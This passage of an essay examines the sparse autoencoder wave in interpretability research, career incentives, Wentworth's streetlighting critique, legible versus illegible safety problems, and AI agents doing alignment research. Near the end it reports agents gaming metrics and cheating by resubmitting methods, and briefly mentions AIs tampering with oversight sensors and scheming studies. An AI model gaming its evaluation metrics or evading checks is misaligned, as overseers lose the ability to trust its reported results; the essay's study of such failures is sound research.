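SAE research continued, judging by the 2026 studies in Lamsiyah's survey. Sceptics also kept using SAEs for exploration. In December 2025, for example, Nanda co-wrote a paper on using them as a toolkit for analysing data. According to the DeepMind team, Anthropic's interpretability researchers used features alongside probes and steering to audit new Claude models.

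Researchers also returned to the tasks on which SAEs had failed. In March 2025, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) had already disputed the conclusion that SAEs work poorly for unlearning. Two papers from September 2026, *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), develop more SAE methods for unlearning. On steering, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows that the usual ways of ranking features often miss the most effective ones. It suggests also considering features that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe, the simple method that had beaten SAEs in the DeepMind experiment.

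## Did career incentives cause the sparse autoencoder wave?

There are two main explanations for the rise and partial fall of SAE research. One is that people joined because SAE projects led to papers, mentors and jobs. The other is that they joined because SAEs had a reasonable chance of transforming interpretability, and the results then disappointed. Both can be true of the same person, since mentors and employers reward work they find promising. The most useful evidence therefore comes from times when the career rewards didn't match the scientific case, such as before SAE work offered any rewards and after the bad results arrived.

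### Evidence for the career explanation

Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Neel Nanda's charisma and the large number of excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. Garriga-Alonso is an interpretability researcher, but he says he didn't follow the topic at its peak in 2024.

Rough numbers make his claim plausible. Nanda had 10 MATS fellows in the winter of 2023–24. If all of them had worked on SAEs for three months and then a four-month extension, they would have amounted to about six full-time researchers over the year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimates that 10 to 50 people worked full-time on sparse coding, so this cohort could have made up 12% to 60% of the total. The real share was probably lower because not every fellow worked on SAEs, but the calculation also leaves out Nanda's other cohorts.

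Nanda is also an author of a little over a quarter (12) of the papers that the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists under sparse coding for 2025. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI is an author of another five. Most of the listed papers involved neither of them.

In November 2023, Gavin, who led the writing of an index of AI safety agendas, guessed that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people already. Gavin also called it an excellent "legible" way into the field, with "lots of pre-chewed projects ready to go". These comments came only weeks after the first big SAE papers, so easy projects can help explain why newcomers chose interpretability, but not why so many of them then chose SAEs.

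In early 2025, researchers on a forum discussed a paper's finding that SAEs seemed to work about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one. A self-described outsider doubted that the news was as bad as it sounded, because about half of mechanistic interpretability was SAE work and so many talented people were unlikely to have gone astray. This is the reasoning behind an information cascade. The commenter was partly right about the paper, since several replies blamed its method of evaluating SAEs. But one SAE researcher answered that the field may have gone astray, though not for the reasons in the paper. The comment shows how an agenda's popularity can reassure outsiders, but it doesn't show why researchers took up SAE work.

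In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Nanda gave a less cynical account of why mechanistic interpretability attracts people. He said that the questions fascinate them, several of its researchers are good at marketing, and newcomers can start without much computing power. Only the last reason has much to do with careers. Nanda also thought that many of these people, possibly including himself, would otherwise not have worked on safety at all. If so, the wave took fewer researchers from other agendas than its size suggests. But he also warned that a bias towards one field leads to systematically misallocated resources.

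### Evidence for a sound bet

Career incentives probably didn't start the wave. Neuroscientists had used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) long before, and Lamsiyah and colleagues trace a similar method for interpreting sentences to 2018. Nanda mentions a 2021 paper that applied these ideas to language models, with the well-known AI researcher Yann LeCun as senior author. Few researchers followed up on any of this work. In 2023, a MATS team supervised by Lee Sharkey and a team at Anthropic both published striking results, when there were still few SAE tools, mentors or jobs to attract researchers.

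The 2023 results gave people a good scientific reason to be excited. Even in Anthropic's tiny one-layer model, the SAE found things the researchers hadn't expected. For example, it had three separate features for Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and numbers. One was for digits, and another was for Base64 that encoded ordinary text. Nanda said he would not have predicted any of this.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team took up SAEs because they might provide an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made many other problems far easier. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had thought SAEs might be a game changer, and that this possibility justified a lot of effort.

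Betting on sparse autoencoder (SAE) research can be right even if the bet fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SAE research is worth 100 if it transforms interpretability and 5 if it only provides a useful tool, and that the next best project is worth 8. SAE research then has the higher expected value if its chance of transforming interpretability is above about 3%.

| Chance that SAEs are transformative | Expected value of SAE research | Better choice |
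|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 5 = 14.5 | SAEs |
| 1% | 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 | The next best project |

A researcher who joins an agenda when its chance of success looks like 10% and leaves when it looks like 1% has made the right choice both times. It is harder to say how many people the field needed to find out which estimate was right. DeepMind's team later blamed its own slow progress on measuring the wrong things. So the agenda may have been worth trying even if the field put too many people on it or tested it too slowly.

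The companies' spending also suggests that they took the idea seriously. Nanda said that Gemma Scope used about 20 petabytes of storage in addition to its computing power, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had scaled SAEs even further. He called this unusual for interpretability research.

Companies have incentives too. *EIS XIII* (2024), a forum post published the day Anthropic released its SAE paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, praised the paper's experiments, but its writer was beginning to suspect "safety washing", meaning work that makes a company look responsible without making its systems much safer. The writer had listed ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier, and the paper fell short of their expectations. But disappointing results can't show a company's motives, since a sincere bet could have produced the same paper.

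### What each explanation predicts

The career explanation and the bet explanation predict different things about who joined, who published the negative results, and what happened after DeepMind's announcement in March 2025.

| Question | Career explanation | Bet explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined? | Mostly newcomers near SAE mentors | Also senior people who didn't need a quick paper |
| Who reported the failures? | Outsiders, and late | People working on SAEs, once they could run good tests |
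| What happened to papers after March 2025? | A slow decline, as SAE projects stayed easy to publish | A quick decline, except on the uses where SAEs did well |
| Did juniors leave later than seniors? | Yes, unless their mentors moved them | No, both left when they saw the evidence |

Senior teams at three large AI companies made SAEs a priority, which fits the bet explanation. Nobody seems to have published data on the seniority of everyone else who joined, so the career explanation may still be right about most newcomers. SAE work could help a career. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the 2023 MATS paper, was a co-author of Anthropic's big SAE paper by May 2024, though he is only one case and Anthropic might have hired him anyway.

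Career pressure also can't be the only reason so much SAE work went into improving reconstruction and sparsity. DeepMind's senior researchers did the same for much of 2024, though they already had jobs. Nanda's explanation, which applies whether or not a researcher needs a paper, is that people can define "sparse" mathematically and then optimise for it, but nobody can define "interpretable" exactly.

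In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues noted that the literature contained "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks. The promising studies each looked closely at a single example, and some used stronger baselines than others. The scarcity of negative results fits the career explanation, because a project in which SAEs lose to a simple method is harder to publish. It also fits a simpler explanation, that few people had run the tests yet.

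But the people who did run them were insiders. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers on Kantamneni's paper did the work in Nanda's own MATS stream. Their new results were "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2025, so a careful negative result could also help a junior researcher's career.

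Nanda had already been cautious in public. He had described SAEs as his team's focus and said he was particularly excited about them, but in 2024 he also said they had yet to beat baselines in a fair comparison on a real task. His NeurIPS talk that December covered their biggest problems. A defender of the career explanation could reply that junior researchers do what their mentor rewards, and that by then Nanda was rewarding tough tests. That may be true, but the career explanation is harder to test if it fits both enthusiasm and criticism.

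The Shallow Review listed 17 outputs on sparse coding in 2024 and more than 40 in 2025, and its estimate of the number of people working on it rose from 10–50 to 50–100. The increase is uncertain because in 2025 the compilers spent about two hours on each entry, up from about one in 2024, and also processed every alignment preprint they could find. The 2025 list includes at least one paper that first appeared in 2024, and it counts papers critical of SAEs, such as Kantamneni's, as work on SAEs.

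Lamsiyah and colleagues sorted their 138 studies by main topic. The share mainly about designing better SAEs fell from 28% (5 of 18) in 2024 to 15% (10 of 66) in 2026, while studies on speech and images rose from none to 11. This partly fits the bet explanation, because the share of work on the method itself shrank as people tried new uses. But the number of design studies did not fall quickly, with 12 in 2025 and 10 in 2026 by mid-October.

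Some of the studies the survey dates to 2026 are older than that, including the paper on random networks that researchers were already arguing about in early 2025. But the survey also cites new work, such as a September 2026 preprint on using SAEs to adjust for confounding factors in text. Only 9 of the 66 studies were mainly about safety or alignment, so much of the continuing work probably comes from language researchers who found a useful free tool. Their choices are weak evidence about the career incentives of alignment researchers.

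Paper counts also miss work that appears only on blogs and forums. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) found only 23 publications for 2024 in a Web of Science search for mechanistic interpretability combined with machine learning. Newcomers often publish on forums first, so paper counts could easily miss a fall in SAE projects by fellows.

**Whether juniors left later.** No dataset follows individual researchers from one agenda to another, but the Shallow Review's lists of example names give some indication. The 2024 entry on sparse coding names ten people. The 2025 entry names only one of them, Leo Gao, and three others (Nanda, Sharkey and Sam Marks) are listed that year under other kinds of interpretability. Seven of the ten still co-authored papers on the 2025 sparse coding list, so prominent researchers had apparently begun to move on while their SAE papers were still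 coming out.

Most of these names belong to established researchers, so they can't show whether juniors stayed longer. Some juniors were still starting SAE projects. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (Nick and Lily, 2025) reported one in August 2025, five months after DeepMind's announcement, with Nanda as a supervisor. Nick and Lily used SAEs to find differences between datasets, look for correlations, and group and search texts. This looks more like a mentor sending juniors to the kind of task on which SAEs had held up than like juniors missing the news.

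Nanda told 80,000 Hours that SAEs had been "a bit of a craze" and that he wrote the March post slightly provocatively to help the field shift, which suggests he thought evidence alone would not move people fast enough. Many readers then took him to mean that SAEs were useless. If researchers had responded only to results, the post's tone would hardly have mattered. Garriga-Alonso thinks researchers took up SAEs by following a prominent mentor, and some probably dropped them for the same reason.

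The evidence suggests that the wave began as a reasonable bet, and that mentoring and easy projects then made it larger. How much larger is unknown. MATS could narrow the uncertainty by comparing the projects its fellows proposed when they applied with the projects they did, before and after March 2025.

### Where did people go next?

Some researchers had left SAEs before DeepMind's announcement. According to Garriga-Alonso, Sharkey's group gave them up for theoretical reasons and began decomposing a network's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. The new approach was no more fashionable. In early 2025, one forum commenter thought it deserved three times the votes it was getting. Sharkey had supervised one of the two papers that started the wave, so his departure fits the bet explanation well.

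Others went in several directions. One person who had worked on DeepMind's experiments said they had mostly moved from mechanistic interpretability to evaluations and other work on model internals. Gao turned to networks with sparse connections. Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, published work on using probes to detect dangerous requests to advanced models. Anthropic's interpretability team moved to tracing how features influence one another. For this it used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what part of a network computes. Nanda called transcoders "ludicrously expensive", even compared with SAEs.

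The free tools also changed in 2026, when Neuronpedia announced support for Gemma Scope 2, the successor to DeepMind's 2024 Gemma Scope. It also announced support for circuit tracing, sparse networks and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written explanations. In its May update, Neuronpedia promised more SAEs as well. A newcomer that year could therefore use the same website to start on any of several methods.

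Pragmatic interpretability is the most obvious candidate for the next agenda that researchers crowd into. Google DeepMind's team used the same document to explain its mistakes with SAEs and to call on others to join its pivot. Nanda promoted the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after publishing the team's two posts on it, and his MATS stream moved in the same direction. He resembles Kitcher's laboratory director, who changes method and takes the students along.

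The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's estimate that 30 to 60 people work on pragmatic interpretability is weak evidence that researchers moved there from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The review gives the same range and the same ten example names for *Other interpretability*, a catch-all entry. The names include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is an obvious pragmatic interpretability researcher. The compilers may have reused the entry, so the figure can't show how many people made the move.

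Pragmatic interpretability is also less likely to concentrate people on one technique, because its supporters choose a problem first and then try the simplest method. Two people with the same training may therefore do very different work. They may still be drawn to similar problems, because beating a baseline is a result others can easily recognize, as a better reconstruction score was in 2024. A fellow with three months to finish a project would have the same reason to pursue that kind of result.

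## Is the whole field tilted toward problems with legible results?

SAE projects attracted people partly because they produced results that others could easily recognise. The same preference could draw researchers across the whole field to agendas where they can show progress and away from the ones that matter most. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth accuses most of the field of this mistake. He calls it *streetlighting*, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there.

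### How Wentworth thinks it happened

Wentworth starts from the claim that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems rather than plausible bottlenecks to human survival. He doesn't defend this claim in the post, saying that answering every researcher's account of why their work matters would take hundreds of pages, and he refers readers to earlier essays. The rest of the post explains how the field got that way. Someone who thinks the popular agendas are the important ones could accept all his explanations and still reject his conclusion.

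His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers on short grants or fellowships. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its reports. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and soon has some small, tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob has made progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

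Nobody in this story behaves badly. Wentworth accepts that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. The mechanism resembles the one in O'Connor's simulation, where a type of laboratory spreads because its members get more positions. It is unclear how strong this effect is in alignment. MATS grants most extension requests, but someone like Alice may never apply.

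Wentworth thinks AI companies select safety strategies in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another has a view that can be stretched to permit racing. Out of cynicism or wishful thinking, the executive adopts a version of the second adviser's view.

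Selection doesn't explain why newcomers drift towards easier problems, so Wentworth adds a psychological account. Carol, another imaginary researcher, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier within seconds. She may justify this afterwards by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, or by saying that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part. But Wentworth thinks that most often her friends treat her work as useful, so she doesn't consider the matter.

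Wentworth blames recruitment for the number of Carols. Many newcomers came through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thinks people need roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist to make progress on the core problems, and that most club members don't have them.

He admits that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that they would find this unfair. The selection story doesn't depend on this speculation and fits what MATS fellows say about needing publications, so it is the better supported part of the argument.

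### Are the hard problems well defined?

Some researchers reply that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. A problem ten times as important as another can still be a worse choice for someone who is a hundred times less likely to solve it. On this view, a field goes wrong only when its researchers stop asking whether their tractable problems are relevant.

They also doubt that anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. People list different core difficulties. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, once published 27 points on which he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early theoretical work on alignment. A researcher who sticks to a "core" problem may therefore spend years on something irrelevant. One critic recalls that decision theory, the study of how an agent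 should choose, once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time, though he wasn't sure of the figure. He suspected that MIRI chose it partly because it was the easiest to hire for among several problems MIRI thought needed solving. If so, theorists can also choose problems partly for convenience.

Many of the supposed core problems are also observations instead of questions. For example, it is true that nobody understands what happens inside a large neural network, but that doesn't tell a researcher what to work on. How to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data is a better-defined question, because researchers could recognise an answer. The critic thought that vague problems sometimes grow into subfields full of dead ends, and gave interpretability as an example. That is awkward for both sides, because others cite interpretability as the field's clearest case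 of researchers choosing problems because they are easy to make progress on.

Carol's justifications also look better on this view, because mathematicians and engineers routinely add a simplifying assumption or solve an easier version first. But this helps only if somebody eventually returns to the hard version, and the critic agreed that, to get published, researchers often exaggerate how realistic their assumptions are.

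Wentworth's point about skills is his weakest. A later review of his post says he is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and critics note that many alignment researchers have doctorates in physics or machine learning. If a lack of talent were the main obstacle, these people should have moved the field towards the problems he cares about. Apparently they haven't, which suggests that incentives matter more, or that they looked at the core problems and disagreed with him.

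An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, objected to the blanket dismissal of mainstream work. He called sparse autoencoders exciting and work on debate vitally important, and thought that frightening demonstrations of AI behaviour probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays. He worried that contempt for mainstream work would make it harder to win support for theory, which he also considers neglected. Another researcher on the theoretical side of the field said that people who disagree with the mainstream should show that their ideas work on a real system, since it is easy to fool oneself with a beautiful idea. This is a good argument for legible results, because they help researchers find their mistakes as well as helping funders choose whom to fund.

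A theorist answered that mainstream work can be valuable, but so many people already do it that the next person can do more good elsewhere.

### Could solving visible problems make things worse?

A related argument concerns which dangers company leaders and policymakers can understand. Here a *legible problem* is one so obvious to them that they would probably refuse to deploy an AI system until researchers had solved it. An *illegible problem* is one they don't understand or notice, so they may deploy the system anyway. A problem can be legible to them even when research results on it are not. For example, executives may well see that a deceptive AI is dangerous but be unable to judge whether a paper on deception is any good.

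Suppose a company's leaders will deploy a powerful system as soon as researchers have solved every legible problem. Solving those problems sooner then brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the others. For this reason, some researchers conclude that work on very legible problems has little value for preventing catastrophe, or even does harm.

| How the field uses its people | Legible problems solved | Illegible problems solved | Years of deployment with illegible problems open |
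|---|---|---|---|
| Current division | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 |
| More people on legible problems | Year 5 | Year 9 | 4 |
| More people on illegible problems | Year 7 | Year 7 | 0 |
| Current division, but leaders come to understand the illegible problems | Year 6 | Year 8 | 0, because the company waits until year 8 |

In the last row, nobody has solved anything sooner, so explaining an obscure danger to decision-makers can be almost as good as removing it. This work suits researchers who have no idea how to solve the problem.

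The argument assumes that companies will wait to deploy until the legible problems are solved. If competition would make this company deploy in year 5 regardless, solving those problems by then would make the system safer. So the argument applies best to cautious companies and to those that regulators can hold back. It also assumes that the two kinds of work are separate. Christiano's case for RLHF was partly that researchers had to learn to align current models before they could align much stronger ones. If so, work on legible problems also speeds up work on the others.

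RLHF is also the main historical example in Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), which criticizes what he calls "pragmatic alignment". Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, uses the term for a culture in which people justified projects by their expected consequences and almost never challenged one another's justifications. This is a much broader target than pragmatic interpretability.

OpenAI's safety researchers first used RLHF to teach agents simple behaviours in toy environments. They then applied it to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. WebGPT let a model browse the internet, and Ngo remembers the project's leader presenting it as alignment work because a model that can look things up may be more honest.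 ChatGPT grew out of these projects. Ngo considers its launch one of the events that most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field.

In response, Christiano argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an *overhang*, a stock of unused capability that companies could exploit all at once. He thinks people would have underestimated AI for longer, then reacted more abruptly.

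Ngo thinks the InstructGPT comparison counts against the first answer, since the larger model had already received that kind of training. Ngo objects to the second because people can use an overhang to defend speeding up any part of AI progress, as long as they assume some other part will act as a brake. People usually assumed that hardware supply would be the brake, but AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Neither of them can test what would have happened otherwise, though, and Ngo doesn't claim to be confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world. Ngo also credits Christiano with correctly predicting a more gradual rise in AI capabilities than Yudkowsky expected.

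Ngo's most general point is that estimates of marginal impact are easily biased. There are so many ways the future might go that researchers can usually find one in which their own project helps, and their job or salary can influence which one they think about. Arguments about crowding rest on the same kind of estimate, so they have the same problem. Researchers still have to choose projects somehow, and one reviewer of Wentworth's post suggested that people with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the problem. But mentors and friends may influence curiosity just as easily.

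### Effort and judged importance

The 2025 *Shallow review* estimates how many people work on different agendas. The table adds up these estimates for four of the review's groups of agendas, counting "100+" as 100.

| Group | Agendas | Full-time equivalents | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 14 | 384 to 934 | 202 |
| Evaluations | 12 | At least 361 | 183 |
| Using AI to oversee or explain AI | 5 | 20 to 80, without debate | 25 |
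| Theory | 9 | 14 to 73, without agent foundations | 65 |

Debate and agent foundations have no separate estimates. The interpretability total is probably too high, because it could exceed the other headcount's figure of roughly 600 technical researchers for the whole field. Some people must be counted under several agendas, and two entries have identical ranges, which may be a copying error.

Still, the tilt towards interpretability and evaluations is large. Even on the figures most favourable to theory, interpretability has about five times as many people. But legibility alone doesn't explain the pattern. The catalogue lists six outputs for debate, which Wentworth gives as an example of an easy agenda, and ten for natural abstractions, the theory agenda it lists him under.

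Judging whether the tilt is a mistake requires some measure of importance. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas on importance and tractability. According to its summary, the most promising areas included tests for deception and for specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Understanding how abilities emerge as models grow and improving oversight of AI agents also did well.

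The topics specialists favour overlap with the popular ones. The *Shallow review* puts the number of people working on capability evaluations at more than 100, and on deception evaluations at 30 to 80. The overlap is less clear for the oversight of agents, where the closest entries are control, with 5 to 50 people, and monitoring models' written reasoning, with 10 to 100. No entry matches emergence and scaling well, perhaps because the catalogue leaves out most research on general capabilities.

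This agreement wouldn't persuade Wentworth, because a rating that rewards tractability rewards choosing problems for being easier to work on. If the scores are multiplied, a problem rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability gets 5, while an easier one rated 3 and 4 gets 12. The specialists also come from the field whose judgement is in dispute. If selection works as he describes, many recognised experts are people who stayed in the field because they could show progress.

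A mismatch between effort and ratings would not show much either. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that an agenda with weight w and n people is worth w√n. The last person adds about w/(2√n). The best division makes this equal across agendas, which means

n₁/n₂ = (w₁/w₂)²

An agenda twice as important as another should then have four times as many people. On the figures above, interpretability has between about 5 and 67 times as many people as theory. The low ratio would be right if interpretability were 2.3 times as important as theory, and the high ratio if it were 8.2 times as important. Few theorists would accept even the lower figure, but they would need evidence other than headcounts to refute it.

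A gap between an agenda's importance and the effort it receives is a reason to look more closely, but it could arise without distorted incentives. Agendas may differ in how much they gain from additional researchers and in whether available recruits have the right skills. Some need much more expensive computing than others. Staffing also lags behind opinion because people hired for one agenda take time to retrain.

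### The case for concentrating

Researchers on the same agenda can share software, trained models and lists of open problems, as they did with SAEs. A crowded agenda also has more people who can spot a mistake. A reader found the bug in Bloom's SAE code soon after Bloom posted it, and researchers on the agenda ran the tests that showed its limits. A lone researcher on an unusual topic might wait years for that kind of criticism.

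Researchers remain useful even if their agenda disappoints. For example, researchers who had trained SAEs later worked on probes, steering and audits of new models. Concentrating around AI companies also gives researchers access to advanced models and to colleagues who know how those models work, though Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some company employees have little more access than academics.

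Trust within a small community also saves time. One researcher told Transformer that vetting a stranger takes far more effort than messaging someone he already knows. The head of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, offer detailed discussion much sooner.

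Transformer's article also criticizes the field because research "coalesces around a few small clusters" and gets too little outside scrutiny. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the established literature. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wryly explained the appeal of mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

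Another group of researchers worried that studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, might repeat the mistakes of ape language research from 50 years ago. Most of the papers they criticised came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. Researchers working on a crowded agenda may therefore be good at finding errors in its methods but bad at questioning assumptions they all share.

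Companies' publication rules can also narrow the topics researchers choose. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large review process, concerned mostly with public image, influenced which projects people were willing to start. A result that the company won't publish can't help a researcher's career, however important it is.

### When AI agents do the legible work

In 2026, AI agents began to do some of the work on legible problems. Many arguments for putting people on those problems assume that only people can do it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents to study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents scored 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the weak supervision allowed, and 1 meant matching a model trained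 on correct answers.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, jailbreaks and *sycophancy*, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and shared the results on a forum.

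The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. A method that closed none of the gap on even one benchmark would score zero. The agents could not see the test questions, copy a stronger model's answers or noticeably damage the model's general abilities.

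The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations, they did better than the untrained models. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

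Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. They paid the researchers $150 an hour and estimate that each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that trained the models. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

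The agents converged on the same approaches more than people do. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on an influential earlier paper. On power-seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. This did no visible harm, since how widely the agents explored didn't predict their scores. Removing the shared forum cut the sycophancy score from 23.3% to 17.1% in a single pair of runs. These results give some support for concentrating effort when everyone agrees on how to measure success.

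Chen and colleagues required two extra agents to propose novel methods. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better, but in the simulated conversations the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

The same approach may work on much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

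### Judging research is harder

AI models are much worse at choosing which research to do. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

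Claude Fable 5 did best, picking the researchers' favourite in 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Almost all the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which are among the best on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question.

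With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement also doubted that the models or the human raters had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% for confident judgements after discussion, and reached 77% only once Baig and colleagues dropped the close cases. If experienced people agree so little about individual proposals, claims that the whole field has its priorities right or wrong deserve little trust.

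People still need to check the agents. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a team at Arcadia Impact describes a researcher who knew the task well but missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that handing alignment research to AI agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

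Whether agents lower the marginal value of human work on legible problems depends on which part of the work a person does. If an agenda has a weight of 10 and 100 researchers, the next person adds about 0.50 under the square-root formula. If agents do the work of another 300 people, the next person adds only 0.25. This seems roughly right for someone who proposes and tunes training methods for a known failure with good benchmarks. If a fellow spends three months on such a project, the paper may also impress employers less, because they know an agent could have produced the method in a day or two.

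The formula doesn't fit people who make the agents more useful. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve scores on a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, so someone had to build several good benchmarks first. Agents also can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed or measured. Chen and colleagues expect rare failures, and those that appear only over days of independent work, to be much slower to fix.

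Cheap agents also make work on illegible problems more urgent. In the invented example, suppose agents solve the legible problems by year 3 while the illegible ones still take until year 8. The company would then deploy with the illegible problems unsolved for five years instead of two. Researchers freed from the legible problems could shorten that time by working on the illegible ones directly. They could also build a convincing test for a danger that few people take seriously, which would let agents start on it and give the company's leaders a reason to wait.

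## What could widen the portfolio, and at what cost?

Researchers, mentors, funders and publishers could all move some effort away from popular agendas. Most of the evidence on whether such efforts work comes from biomedicine, where economists have compared different kinds of grants, and very little comes from alignment.

### What one researcher can do

A researcher choosing a project can ask what would happen if they didn't do it. If someone else would publish nearly the same paper within a few months, the project adds little, however important its agenda. Researchers' own estimates of this are easily biased, so a colleague from another agenda may judge better. Acting on the answer can also mean giving up expected credit, as it would for the first person to leave the crowded agenda in the invented example with 20 researchers, even though leaving would help the group.

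Setting a deadline is a less demanding option. A fellow might give a fashionable technique six weeks to beat the simplest existing method, then write up the result either way and move on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends a similar pause during open-ended exploration, though it bases this advice on its own experience, not on a comparison with people who did otherwise. Deadlines also favour projects that show early signs of success, so using them everywhere would strengthen the pull towards legible results. They make most sense on popular agendas, where others will continue the work if one person stops.

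Another plan is to build credentials on a popular agenda and switch to a neglected one later. Some evidence from other sciences supports it. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when researchers became more specialised by one standard deviation, their papers received about 25% more citations, with the largest reward early in a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more after that. This pattern is only a correlation, and some early switchers may have moved because their first topic was going badly.

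The plan also depends on the researcher actually switching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of someone's work adds 1 on the popular agenda and 5 on the neglected one. If they go straight to the neglected agenda, they have an even chance of finding a lasting place there and otherwise leave the field. If they first spend three years on the popular agenda, they can certainly get a place on the neglected one, but they take it only with probability s. Over ten years, going straight there adds 0.5 × 10 × 5 = 25 on average. Building credentials first adds

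3 + 7 × (5s + 1 − s) = 10 + 28s

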